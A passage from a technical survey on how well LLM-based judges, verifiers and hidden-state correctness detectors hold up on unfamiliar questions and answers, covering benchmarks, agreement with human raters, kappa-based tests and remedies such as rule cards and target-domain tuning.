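| Auto-J-13B | 77.8 | 72.2 | 53.6 | 0.614 |
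| Prometheus-13B | 24.6 | 29.0 | 16.2 | 0.864 |
| Prometheus-13B, scoring the answers separately | 54.2 | 45.3 | 47.8 | – |
| GPT-3.5, untuned | 72.6 | 64.4 | 42.7 | 0.636 |
| GPT-4, untuned | 84.2 | 75.8 | 56.9 | 0.742 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that each judge did best under its own training scheme and much worse under others. The largest drops came when the format changed. JudgeLM and PandaLM, which were trained to compare pairs of answers, had correlations of only about 0.4 when scoring single answers. Prometheus performed very poorly when comparing pairs.

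The fifth row shows Prometheus's results when Huang and colleagues had it score the two answers one at a time, as in its tuning, and counted the higher-scoring answer as its choice. On JudgeLM's test set, this raised its accuracy from 24.6% to 54.2% with the same questions and answers. On Auto-J's set, its accuracy rose from 16.2% to 47.8%, which is better than JudgeLM, PandaLM and GPT-3.5. Much of the apparent failure on new questions therefore came from the unfamiliar task.

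When the format stays the same, the losses are smaller and less consistent. JudgeLM's accuracy was 14.2 points lower on PandaLM's test set than on its own. But GPT-3.5 also scored 8.2 points lower on PandaLM's set, and PandaLM, which was tuned for that set, beat JudgeLM on it by only 0.8 points. GPT-4 labelled JudgeLM's data, whereas people labelled PandaLM's test set, so JudgeLM may have lost some accuracy by reproducing GPT-4's preferences.

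PandaLM scored 69.0% on its own test set and 66.4% on JudgeLM's. That 2.6-point drop understates the loss, because JudgeLM's set was easier. On that set, PandaLM scored 16 points below JudgeLM and 6 points below GPT-3.5. JudgeLM was tuned on instructions from several collections and answers from 11 models, while PandaLM's tuning data used one collection and five models. This may be why JudgeLM transferred better, although the two judges also have different base models.

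The Prometheus results also show that an evaluator's designers and other people can differ on what counts as new data. Prometheus's correlations were nearly the same on the in-distribution and out-of-distribution parts of its test data, at 0.864 and 0.869. But GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers and supplied the scores for both the tuning data and the tests, so even the out-of-distribution part had much in common with the tuning data.

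Huang and colleagues then tested the judges on pairs in which the wrong answer looks better than the right one, for example because it is more fluent or detailed. On four sets of such pairs, the tuned judges chose the right answer only 17% to 47% of the time, compared with 64% to 77% for GPT-4. On ordinary pairs from the same benchmark, the tuned judges were right 53% to 70% of the time. The failures come mainly from features of the answers and are consistent with the judges having learned shortcuts based on style.

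The researchers argue that tuning turns an LLM into a narrow classifier. They tuned DeBERTa, a model about 20 times smaller than the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, on JudgeLM's data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test set, against 82.4% for Vicuna tuned on the same data, so a high score on that test evidently doesn't require the broad abilities of an LLM. This doesn't prove that the larger judges had lost those abilities, but another result suggests they had. When the researchers prompted JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before giving a verdict, both still answered in their usual format.

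### Newer judges on harder comparisons

More recent judges start from much stronger LLMs, and some reason at length before giving a verdict. *JudgePanel* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight tuned judges and four general LLMs with its own new judge. The tests included RewardBench, which has 2,985 comparisons, and JudgeBench, which has 620 difficult ones about knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They also included RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can detect small differences in content. The table shows some of the accuracies.

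| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, general LLM | 84.5% | 63.1% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, general LLM | 89.9% | 67.1% | 85.2% |
| Self-Taught-Eval-70B, tuned | 90.5% | 63.1% | 74.6% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B, tuned | 90.5% | 65.8% | 74.5% |
| JudgePanel-14B, tuned | 91.3% | 74.5% | 87.5% |

Qian and colleagues give Skywork-Critic as an example of a judge that does well on one benchmark and poorly on another, which they attribute to narrow tuning data. However, most of its 24.6-point drop in accuracy from RewardBench to JudgeBench reflects how hard JudgeBench is, since Llama-3.3-70B, which was not tuned as a judge, drops by 21.4 points. The benefit of tuning does shrink on the other benchmarks. Skywork-Critic leads Llama-3.3 by 6.0 points on RewardBench, 2.8 on JudgeBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, and trails it by 1.2 on a large multilingual set of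 human preferences. The 2.8-point lead could be chance, because JudgeBench has only 620 comparisons.

JudgePanel is more encouraging. Qian and colleagues had several LLMs judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' replies. When the LLMs disagreed, they discussed the pair, and a final judge settled any remaining dispute. For tuning data, Qian and colleagues kept about 8,500 discussions whose verdict matched the human vote. They tuned Qwen3-14B to write out such a discussion by itself, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

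Tuning JudgePanel on everyday chat raised its accuracy from 86.2% to 91.3% on RewardBench and from 72.3% to 87.5% on RM-Bench, although the tuning data contained none of the benchmark questions or answers. Some of what the judge learned therefore carried over to quite different comparisons. Further tuning on 200 to 500 examples similar to those in each benchmark added 3.5 points on JudgeBench and 2.0 to 2.5 on the other two. If we treat these adapted versions as judges tuned for the target questions, the original JudgePanel lost little accuracy from the change of dataset, though tuning on more target examples might reveal a larger loss.

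### Scores that belong to the answering model

Some of the strongest claims about generalisation concern the model that an evaluator helped to train. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a 7-billion-parameter verifier that compares answers with a reference and gives a graded reward. They used it to train an answering model of the same size by reinforcement learning. That model beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which is about ten times larger, by 8.6%, and they report strong generalisation to seven out-of-distribution benchmarks.

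This is good evidence that the verifier is useful, since a very unreliable reward would be unlikely to produce such a model. But the 8.6% lead and the success on the seven benchmarks are the answering model's. A verifier can be used in training without ever judging an answer to a benchmark question, so the result doesn't show how accurate this verifier would be on those questions.

Liu and colleagues tested this verifier directly. It scored 78.5% on VerifierBench and 82.4% on the hard part of the other VerifyBench, close to the xVerify models' scores. On VerifierBench's mathematics questions it scored 71.2%, well above the xVerify models' 62% to 64%. Like xVerify, it could not follow the other benchmark's instructions.

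An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that the two kinds of score can be only loosely related. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with rewards from different evaluators and measured its improvement on the 2024 AIME competition.

| Evaluator supplying the reward | Accuracy on VerifierBench | Answering model's gain on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues' verifier | 78.5% | 14.7 points |
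| Qwen2.5-32B, untuned | 63.8% | 16.9 points |
| Qwen3-14B, untuned | 73.3% | 17.1 points |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 18.5 points |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 18.5 points |

The untuned Qwen2.5-32B was 14.7 points less accurate than Su and colleagues' verifier on VerifierBench but produced a slightly better answering model. The two versions of CompassVerifier differed in accuracy by 3.3 points but produced equal gains. VerifierBench was built partly from Qwen2.5's disagreements, so it understates how good that model is on ordinary answers, and the AIME has only 30 questions a year. Even so, an answering model's progress is an imprecise measure of an evaluator.

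### Detectors that read a model's internal states

The evaluators so far judge the text of an answer, but others use the internal computations of the LLM that writes it. As an LLM processes a question, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called hidden states. In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to predict from one middle layer's hidden states whether the LLM's answer would be correct. GPT-4o labelled the training answers by comparing them with references, but the trained network does not use references.

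The detector was trained on one of four question sets and tested on the others. TriviaQA, NQ-Open and WebQuestions ask for short facts, while MMLU-Pro is multiple-choice. Qwen2.5-7B wrote all the answers, so the answering model was the same in every test. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, where 50 is equivalent to random guessing.

| What the detector reads | Trained and tested on the same set | Trained on one set, tested on another |
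|---|---|---|
| Question only | 82–87 | Mostly 72–88 |
| Question and answer | 87–94 | Mostly 75–93 |

Detectors transferred well in many cases, and one trained on all four sets together did well on each. The first column uses the best layer for each case and the second uses a single fixed layer, so the two aren't strictly comparable, and the losses may look slightly larger than they are.

The question-only result also suggests that the detector may have learned to recognise signs that the LLM is unfamiliar with a topic, since the LLM hasn't yet written an answer to check. These signs could look much the same for a trivia question as for a law question, so they would carry over between subjects more easily than knowledge of any one subject. They would be less useful when the LLM is confidently wrong, and a detector trained on one LLM's hidden states can't simply be moved to another LLM.

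AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so Bhatnagar and colleagues' transfer results support using the detector to rank answers to new questions. A developer who wants yes-or-no verdicts would still need some labelled answers to those questions to set a cut-off.

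## Comparisons with human judgement

The tests in the last section mostly took the label of each answer as given. For open-ended questions, the labels come from people, who can disagree with each other. If an evaluator agrees with them less on new questions, the cause may be this disagreement rather than the evaluator.

### Four readings of a gap

An evaluator may agree with a panel of teachers less on history answers than on algebra answers for several reasons. It may be worse at judging history. The teachers may be less reliable on history, perhaps because none of them teaches it. The history questions may allow several good answers, as "What caused the First World War?" does, so that careful teachers accept different ones. The evaluator and the teachers may also apply different standards, for instance if only the evaluator penalises answers that omit dates.

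Agreement among the teachers themselves narrows the choice.

| Reading | Agreement among people | Evaluator's agreement with people | A further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator got worse | Steady | Falls | Its disagreements follow no single rule |
| The standards differ | Steady | Falls | Its disagreements mostly run one way, such as too strict |
| People got less reliable | Falls | Falls | A rater who marks the same answer again often changes the verdict |
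| Several answers are acceptable | Falls | Falls | Each rater repeats the same verdict and can defend it |

Comparing correlation with kappa can reveal that an LLM judge is consistently stricter or more lenient than people. *Judge's Verdict* describes a hypothetical LLM that scores every answer about 0.3 points lower than people do, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them could be 0.95 and its kappa only 0.45, because a constant offset lowers kappa but not correlation. A developer could correct that judge by adding 0.3 to its scores, but no such adjustment would correct scattered errors.

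### Scaling by human agreement

A simple way to allow for human disagreement is to divide the evaluator's kappa with people by the kappa between people:

$$\text{share of the human level} = \frac{\kappa_{EH}}{\kappa_{HH}}.$$

In an invented example, human agreement falls from 0.85 on the tuning questions to 0.50 on the new ones, and the evaluator's agreement with people falls from 0.80 to 0.46. Relative to human agreement, the evaluator does almost as well as before, going from 94% of the human level (0.80 / 0.85) to 92% (0.46 / 0.50), despite the large raw drop of 0.34.

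It may still be less accurate. Suppose that half of the answers are correct, that each rater errs equally often on correct and incorrect answers, and that the raters' errors are independent. If a person is right with probability $h$ and the evaluator with probability $e$, then

$$\kappa_{HH} = (2h - 1)^2, \qquad \kappa_{EH} = (2e - 1)(2h - 1), \qquad \frac{\kappa_{EH}}{\kappa_{HH}} = \frac{2e - 1}{2h - 1}.$$

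Under these assumptions, the kappas in the example imply that human accuracy fell from 96% to 85% and the evaluator's from 93% to 83%. The ratio shows that the evaluator is still nearly as good as one human rater, but someone who relies on its verdicts will meet more than twice as many mistakes. If the new questions have several acceptable answers, "accuracy" has no clear meaning, and the ratio measures only how close the evaluator comes to agreeing with the panel as well as a human rater does.

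The ratio also becomes unstable when people hardly agree. If human agreement is 0.10 and the evaluator's is 0.09, the evaluator reaches 90% of the human level, but the labels contain so little shared judgement that this figure means almost nothing.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether an evaluator gets worse in a new domain. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used GPT-5-nano, with prompting alone, to judge answers to engineering and cooking questions, and compared its judgements with those of three annotators on 60 items in each domain. The judge agreed with people 62% to 80% of the time, and people agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. These ranges are similar, but an agreement rate of 70% on 60 items has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the comparison could miss a sizeable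 drop in agreement from one domain to the other.

### When people share an error

The ratio depends on human errors being independent. Suppose 100 pupils each answer one question about falling objects. Fifty answer correctly, and another 20 say that a heavier ball falls faster in a vacuum. Three raters with no training in physics accept all 20 of those answers and make no mistakes on the other 80, so they agree on every answer and their kappa is 1.

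| | Evaluator with the same misconception | Evaluator that makes no mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa with each rater | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Share of the human level | 100% | 60% |
| True accuracy | 80% | 100% |

The ratio ranks the worse evaluator far above the better one. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, because they would make the same mistake. This risk applies to LLM evaluators, which learn from human writing and can pick up common misconceptions from it.

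Labels from physicists would expose the error, as would an objective answer such as a measurement, a computed result or a program that passes its tests. Experts can also share errors, especially on questions at the edge of their field, so an objective answer is the better check where one exists.

### The same answers under three criteria

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, changed only the criterion and kept the questions, answers and raters fixed, whereas in most comparisons all three change together. They used 1,182 answers to questions about health, finance and everyday life in eight Indian languages, each rated by three people. The researchers prompted five LLMs, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, to score the same answers, and did not tune them.

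One of the three criteria, task quality, is whether the answer meets requirements that a rater can verify. The researchers class the other two, linguistic acceptability and hallucinations (invented content), as subjective. The table gives average correlations between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | Two people | Judge and person | Two judges | Judge's share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
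| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.418 | 0.530 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.207 | 0.356 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.239 | 0.349 | 66% |

People agreed less with each other on the subjective criteria, but the judges' agreement with people fell much more, so disagreement among people explains only part of the drop. On linguistic acceptability, two judges agreed with each other as well as two people did (second-to-last column). If the judges had just been guessing more, they would also have agreed less with each other, so they seem to share a standard that differs from the human one.

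Averaging several judges' scores removes the errors peculiar to each judge but keeps the errors they share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested groups of one to five judges and estimated how well an unlimited number would do. Two judges were enough to match a single human rater on task quality, but on the subjective criteria even the estimated limit fell slightly short. For linguistic acceptability, the limit's correlation with the average of two people was about 0.40, compared with 0.43 for a single human rater. For hallucinations, the figures were 0.43 and 0.44, a gap so small that slightly different judges might have closed it.

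The researchers also show how easily an unfair comparison can hide such a gap. Many studies compare a judge with the average of several raters, and then compare the result with the agreement between two individual people. The average is an easier target because the raters' separate errors partly cancel. With $m$ raters, the judge's correlation rises to

$$r_{EH}\sqrt{\frac{m}{1 + (m - 1)\,r_{HH}}}.$$

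For task quality this gives 0.418 × 1.24 = 0.519, which is what the study measured. The judges would then appear to beat the human level of 0.474, even though a judge agrees with one person less than another person does.

The contrast between criteria is limited evidence because it rests on a single objective criterion and the results varied widely between languages. Judges agreed with one another more than with people by 0.227 in Bengali, but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

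In a separate part of the study, the researchers tuned three open models, with 24 to 32 billion parameters, to act as judges. They tuned them on human ratings of answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, and tested them on other questions from the same source. Before tuning, the models used only about a third of the range of scores that people used. Afterwards they used slightly more than the human range, but their scores matched human scores only a little better, with the correlation rising from 0.081 to 0.129. This set has only one merged human score per answer, so the judges' agreement with people can't be compared with people's agreement with each other.

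### Judges at the human level

*Judge's Verdict* tested 54 prompted LLMs on a task with less room for differing standards. Three expert annotators and each LLM compared 1,994 answers with reference answers, and marked each as wrong, partly right or right. The questions came from six collections, including Wikipedia passages, technical support and corporate documents. To reach the top tier, an LLM needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score and a kappa close to or above the human one. The second condition uses

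$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{LLM}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between pairs of people. Of the 54 LLMs, 27 reached the top tier. The paper calls 23 of them "human-like", with $z$ between −1 and 1, and the other four "super-consistent", with $z$ above 1.

The boundary between these groups is not very informative, because the standard deviation is calculated from only three numbers, one for each pair of the three raters. One LLM with a kappa of 0.804 counts as super-consistent, while GPT-4.5, with 0.806, counts as human-like. By the formula in the scaling example, agreement above the human level could result from an evaluator being more accurate than a typical person or from it repeating the mistakes people have in common. The highest kappa, 0.813, belongs to Mixtral-8x22B,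 which also wrote some of the answers. The main results pool all six collections, so they do not show whether a judge stays at the human level on each one.

In *CulturalRiddles*, Nguyen, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined individual mistakes made despite a high kappa. Their benchmark contains 6,191 riddles written by native speakers from 62 communities. One German riddle asks for the name of "the German 9/11", and the reference answer is *Schicksalstag* ("day of fate"), a name for 9 November. Native speakers labelled 68,067 model answers. Two prompted LLMs, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judged answers using the same information the annotators had.

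On 4,018 answers that two people had labelled, the kappa between people was 0.80 for whether an answer was correct, and the kappa between a judge and a person was 0.79 to 0.81. By the usual standard, each judge could replace a person. But the two judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, and these followed a pattern:

- Both judges accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected, and 6.9% of those from GPT-5.5. These were the two strongest models in the benchmark.
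- Each judge rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that people had labelled as valid but different from the reference. It rejected only about 5% of those labelled simply as correct.

The leniency towards strong models fits the earlier finding that verifiers miss more errors when a stronger model writes the answer. Bias towards models from a judge's own family can't fully explain it, because neither judge is related to GPT-5.5. The figure for valid alternatives is less certain, since annotators often disagreed about which answers needed that label.

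A common safeguard is to accept a machine verdict only when two judges give the same score, as Nguyen and colleagues did. This safeguard is weaker when the judges share errors. Suppose each judge is wrong on 9% of answers. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on about 0.8%. If they share two-thirds of their errors, both are wrong on 6%, and the rule accepts all of those wrong verdicts.

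Agreement also varied widely between communities. The kappa between judges and people ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan, while the kappa between people, measured in fewer communities, ranged from 0.59 for Ukrainian to 1.00 for Luganda. A low figure for one community could therefore reflect the judge, the raters or the riddles, and the overall kappa of about 0.80 is a poor guide to agreement in any one community.

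### Cases that people and judges find hard

Subtracting the human loss from an evaluator's loss, as an earlier section did, assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for the evaluator. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, using summaries of news articles. Judging a summary is similar to judging an answer to a question. Eight people and 17 prompted LLMs with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters scored 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria.

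A harsh rater gives low scores without finding a summary hard to judge, so the researchers needed to separate harshness from difficulty. They used an extension of the Rasch model:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{score } c + 1)}{P(\text{score } c)} = \theta_i - \rho_r - \delta_d - \tau_c.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the quality of summary $i$, $\rho_r$ is the severity of rater $r$, $\delta_d$ is how hard it is to score well on criterion $d$, and $\tau_c$ is the difficulty of moving up from score $c$. The fitted model predicts every rating. If it predicts 4.2 from a lenient rater and 3.6 from a strict one, but they give 5 and 2, the errors are 0.8 and 1.6, which average 1.2. A high average means the group finds that case hard to judge consistently. The researchers fitted the model separately to ratings from people and from LLMs, then compared the results.

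The two groups' estimates had a correlation of 0.37 for quality but only 0.15 for difficulty. With only the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs, the rank correlation rose to 0.69 for quality but was 0.09 for difficulty, so weak LLMs and inexpert raters were not the main reason for the low correlation on difficulty. Some of it must be due to noise, because three ratings give only a rough estimate of how hard a case is.

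The differences between criteria are less easily explained by noise. The table shows the share of cases harder than the group's own median.

| Criterion | Hard for people | Hard for LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the article's facts | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

If new questions require more fact-checking, LLM judges could perform worse while human raters agree with each other about as often as before. More questions about a text's coherence could instead lower human agreement with little effect on the judges, which would then look better than they are when compared with humans.

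The riddles gave a different result. When the two judges disagreed about whether an answer was correct, people disagreed 27% of the time, 8.4 times as often as on other answers. This may be because a riddle has a reference answer and is marked right or wrong, so an ambiguous answer is hard for everyone to judge, whereas a score from 1 to 5 leaves more room for raters to find different things difficult.

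### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether an LLM is good enough to replace a human rater, which none of the measures above provides. The test needs at least three human annotators and typically 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the LLM agree with the others. Suppose three teachers and an LLM mark 100 answers. With teacher A left out, the LLM agrees with teachers B and C better than A does on 12 answers, A agrees better on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the LLM is at least as good as A on 82% of answers, and A is at least as good as the LLM on 88%.

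People cost more than LLMs, so the test allows the LLM to be somewhat worse. If $\rho^f$ and $\rho^h$ are the two shares, the LLM beats this teacher when the data show, with statistical significance, that

$$\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon.$$

Calderon and colleagues recommend an allowance $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for other skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers. In the example, the LLM trails by 0.06. The result is clearly significant with $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 ($t$ = −2.6) but not with $\varepsilon$ = 0.1 ($t$ = −0.7). The comparison is then repeated for teachers B and C, with a correction for multiple tests, and the LLM passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

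The researchers tried six prompted LLMs on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with some form of prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, in which experts compare two LLMs' conversations with a user. This makes it the dataset closest to a pairwise judge's task. It is also the smallest, with about 82 items per annotator, which makes passing harder. Results varied even within a dataset: on images of skin lesions, the LLMs that could read images passed on questions about colour but did poorly on those about shape.

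*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to data in which different people label different items. The test repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and measures how much agreement changes. It allows agreement to fall by up to a tenth of the existing disagreement, so if human agreement is 0.60, it may fall by up to 0.04.

With the default prompt, 71 of 201 combinations of LLM and dataset passed, and 95 passed when each LLM used its best prompt. Whether a combination passed depended most on the dataset. All 11 LLMs passed at judging opinions in restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, although people agreed almost perfectly on it (0.90). Replacing one person's label with an LLM's on that dataset cut agreement to between 0.18 and 0.61.

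One dataset, of photographs, had known correct labels as well as human ones. Nine combinations of LLM and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed the test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. This is good evidence that the test works when human labels are sound. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the LLM shares with people. They advise using it only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because an LLM that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1.

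### What a pass allows elsewhere

Passing the test on school chemistry supports using the LLM in place of a teacher from the same pool, on questions and answers like those in the sample. It gives no statistical support for using the LLM on history or university chemistry. Calderon and colleagues advise testing each domain separately. Five domains with three annotators each would require 15 comparisons, with one correction covering all of them. The conclusion might then be "passes in three of five domains". For hundreds of domains, where labelling a sample from each would cost too much, they suggest testing a representative selection but leave the problem open.

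After a judge passes a comparison with human judgement, a change in the answers can also make that result out of date. If a stronger LLM starts writing the answers, the judge may accept more errors than it did in the sample, as both judges of riddles did with the strongest models. Judges of harmful content also become less reliable when the attacks, the models under attack or the kinds of harm change, according to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026).

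Whether an LLM reaches the human level also depends on which people it is compared with. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four LLMs passed the test when compared with the whole pool of raters. When Omar and colleagues repeated the test within 13 groups, defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters. A question set with different users may therefore need a different panel of raters.

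Both studies tested only prompted LLMs. Neither test depends on how the developer made the evaluator, so both would also work for tuned evaluators, as long as the sample excludes the questions used for tuning.

### When failures are rare

In live use, people often check only the responses that the evaluator flags. The share of flags that are correct, or precision, depends on what proportion of the responses are faulty, and faulty responses can be very rare. Suppose an evaluator catches 95% of faulty responses and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones.

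| Among 100,000 responses | 1 in 10 is faulty | 1 in 1,000 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty responses flagged | 9,500 | 95 |
| Sound responses flagged | 900 | 999 |
| Share of flags that are right | 91% | 9% |

In the second column, the evaluator judges 99% of all responses correctly, but a reviewer who sees only the responses it flags would conclude that it is nearly always wrong.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators built by MagicSchool, a company that provides AI tools for schools. Each is an LLM prompted to look for one kind of failure, such as a false claim or excessive praise. On a benchmark of 2,482 synthetic cases, the original evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 (0.6%) were correct. The company then rewrote the instructions, chose a model for each evaluator and, for most of them, required several runs to agree before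 raising a flag. The new versions raised 88 flags, of which 43 (49%) were correct.

The 0.6% figure understates how well the original evaluators performed. Each evaluator judged every case, giving 52,122 verdicts in total, and under 8% of these were false alarms. Real failures were so rare that false alarms still far outnumbered them. The changes cut false alarms from 3,978 to 45, which accounts for most of the improvement.

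Both percentages should be treated with caution. The company used fixed rules as well as human review in the first audit, while people checked every flag in the second. It also used the same benchmark to choose the changes and to measure their effect, so the 49% may not hold on new cases. In a separate test, the new evaluators caught all 570 severe failures, but the company had designed these to be unmistakable, so the result is little evidence of how well the evaluators catch borderline ones.

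The figures from real use are less direct evidence. Over six months, the evaluators made 2.5 million judgements and flagged 140,000 failures, and a second LLM did not confirm 94% of those flags. This shows how unstable the flags were, but the second LLM could also have been wrong, and no person settled the disagreements.

None of the four readings explains one incident at the company. The share of responses that passed the evaluator of factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, and Rohlfs and colleagues traced the drop to a change in measurement: a supplier had upgraded the LLM behind the evaluator. A developer who compares scores from different dates therefore has to make sure that the evaluator still uses the same model.

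## Measures that have been tested against the loss

A developer who expects new questions can improve the evaluator or change how they use its verdicts. Researchers have tested both approaches, but seldom on questions that differ only in topic or difficulty from those used to tune the evaluator.

### Wider coverage and reasoning before the verdict

xVerify gives its verdict as a single token, so it has no room to work out whether two equations describe the same line. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SCI-Verifier*, trained two verifiers, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, that reason briefly first. Both need a reference answer. Their 14,000 training examples cover mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general science questions. To add unfamiliar forms of answer, LLMs rewrote some reference answers, for instance 80 °C as 353 K. Larger models wrote out their reasoning about the examples,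 and the researchers kept only short, clear explanations for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed, with a penalty for long outputs.

The researchers' own benchmark comes from the same pool as the training data, so the two outside benchmarks are the better test. All the figures are accuracies.

| Verifier | SCI-Verifier's own benchmark | VerifierBench | The other VerifyBench, hard part |
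|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | 75.2% | 78.0% | 83.2% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 78.0% | 89.9% | 88.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, not tuned as a verifier | 74.5% | 85.6% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5, not tuned as a verifier | 84.9% | 91.8% | 90.4% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 86.3% | 93.0% | 90.3% |

On its own benchmark, SCI-Verifier-8B made 46% fewer errors than Qwen3-8B. On two outside benchmarks it made 52% and 38% fewer, so most of the benefit carried over. Its lead in points shrank from 11.8 to 7.5 and 5.9, but Qwen3-8B also made fewer errors on the outside benchmarks, leaving less room for improvement. The comparison is slightly loose because SCI-Verifier started from the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

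Zheng and colleagues ran ablations, which change one part of the training at a time. Accuracy dropped substantially when they trained on the same data without reasoning. Training on full-length explanations made the outputs much longer but no more accurate. Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning improved results mainly across different datasets. None of the ablations removed a subject from the training data, so the contribution of covering more subjects is unknown.

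SCI-Verifier also worked well with new instructions. When the researchers replaced its usual prompt with an adapted version of xVerify's, SCI-Verifier-8B lost 0.6 points on the hard part of the other VerifyBench, while CompassVerifier-7B lost 7.2.

Physics remained the evaluator's weakest subject, at 79.6%. Some of the training labels may also be wrong. LLMs assigned most of them, whereas experts labelled the test examples. The instructions for rewriting answers list "ice bath" among the equivalents of 80 °C, so a few of the rewrites must be false.

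### Comparison rules that people can edit

AutoVerifier, the system by Zhao and colleagues that runs fixed rules before an LLM, keeps its criteria for comparing answers outside the model. An LLM groups the verifier's recurring mistakes and drafts a "rule card" for each group, covering when the rule applies, how to compare the answers, and when to abstain. If ordinary code can make the comparison, the card becomes a small program that returns correct, incorrect or no verdict. Otherwise it becomes advice in the LLM's prompt.

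One card covers answers with missing units. If the reference is 6.79 Nm and the answer is 6.79, the rule accepts the answer only if the question specifies the unit. Another card corrected a rule that ignored capital letters. Ignoring them is harmless for most words, but it makes the genotypes AaCCRr and AaCCrr look identical, so the revised rule preserves case in such strings.

The system tests each rule on 5,000 labelled examples before adopting it, and rejects any rule that produces even one wrong verdict. This check matters because a small set of generic rules that the researchers tried for comparison decided 502 benchmark examples but introduced 15 new errors.

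The final rules gave verdicts on 42% of the 5,000 examples used to build them and 32% of 8,295 new examples from four benchmarks. On the benchmarks, they corrected 149 of the LLM's errors, and all 2,665 of their verdicts matched the labels. This is surprising, because if even 1% of those labels were wrong, correct verdicts would have disagreed with about 27 of them. The rules may apply mostly to examples with clear labels.

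Average accuracy rose by 1.76 points, equal to a fifth of the LLM's errors. The gain ranged from 0.6 points on the easiest benchmark to 3.1 on SCI-Verifier's. The most useful group of rules caught invalid or contradictory outputs.

Rules of this kind need a reference answer and can't supply missing knowledge. A new marking scheme can make a rule wrong, but a person can find and change the rule much more easily than a standard stored in a model's weights. More rules would not resolve every remaining disagreement, because 53 of the 80 that the researchers examined by hand involved doubtful labels or ambiguous questions.

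### Labelled examples from the target questions

The most direct remedy is to tune the evaluator on some of the new questions. Tuning JudgePanel, the 14-billion-parameter judge by Qian and colleagues, takes only 200 to 500 labelled pairs. A panel of LLMs discusses each pair, as in the judge's original training, and the researchers then train a small set of added weights on the discussions that reach the labelled verdict. This training takes about five minutes on eight GPUs, compared with 22 hours for the original reinforcement learning.

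The pairs came from datasets related to each benchmark but separate from it. Besides the gains of 2.0 to 3.5 points above, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on PPE, a multilingual set of human preferences. The largest gain was on JudgeBench, but consistent accuracy, a stricter measure, rose there by only 1.6 points, from 68.0% to 69.6%, or about ten pairs. Two hundred examples were enough for some improvement, and the benefit levelled off after about 500.

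This method can't teach the judge much about the hardest target questions, because the researchers discard every pair that the panel of LLMs misjudges. They also didn't compare it with the same amount of extra training on general data, so part of the gain may come from the extra training itself rather than from the use of target questions.

After this step, the benchmark score no longer measures out-of-distribution generalisation. It corresponds to $T$, the score of an evaluator tuned for the target, rather than to $S$. A developer who adds olympiad problems to the tuning data can report how well the judge handles them, but needs another kind of question to test how it handles unfamiliar questions. Continued training on a newer model's answers instead addresses a shift in the answers.

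### Choosing judges by predicted reliability

A developer with several judges can try to use the right one for each case. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Who Judges the Judge?*, built a system called Jury-on-Demand around ten LLMs. For each LLM, they trained a small model to predict whether its score would be close to the human one. This model sees only features of the text, such as length, readability and topic. The system picks the LLMs with the highest predicted reliability and averages their scores, using the reliabilities $r_i$ as weights:

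$$\text{final score} = \frac{\sum_i r_i s_i}{\sum_i r_i}.$$

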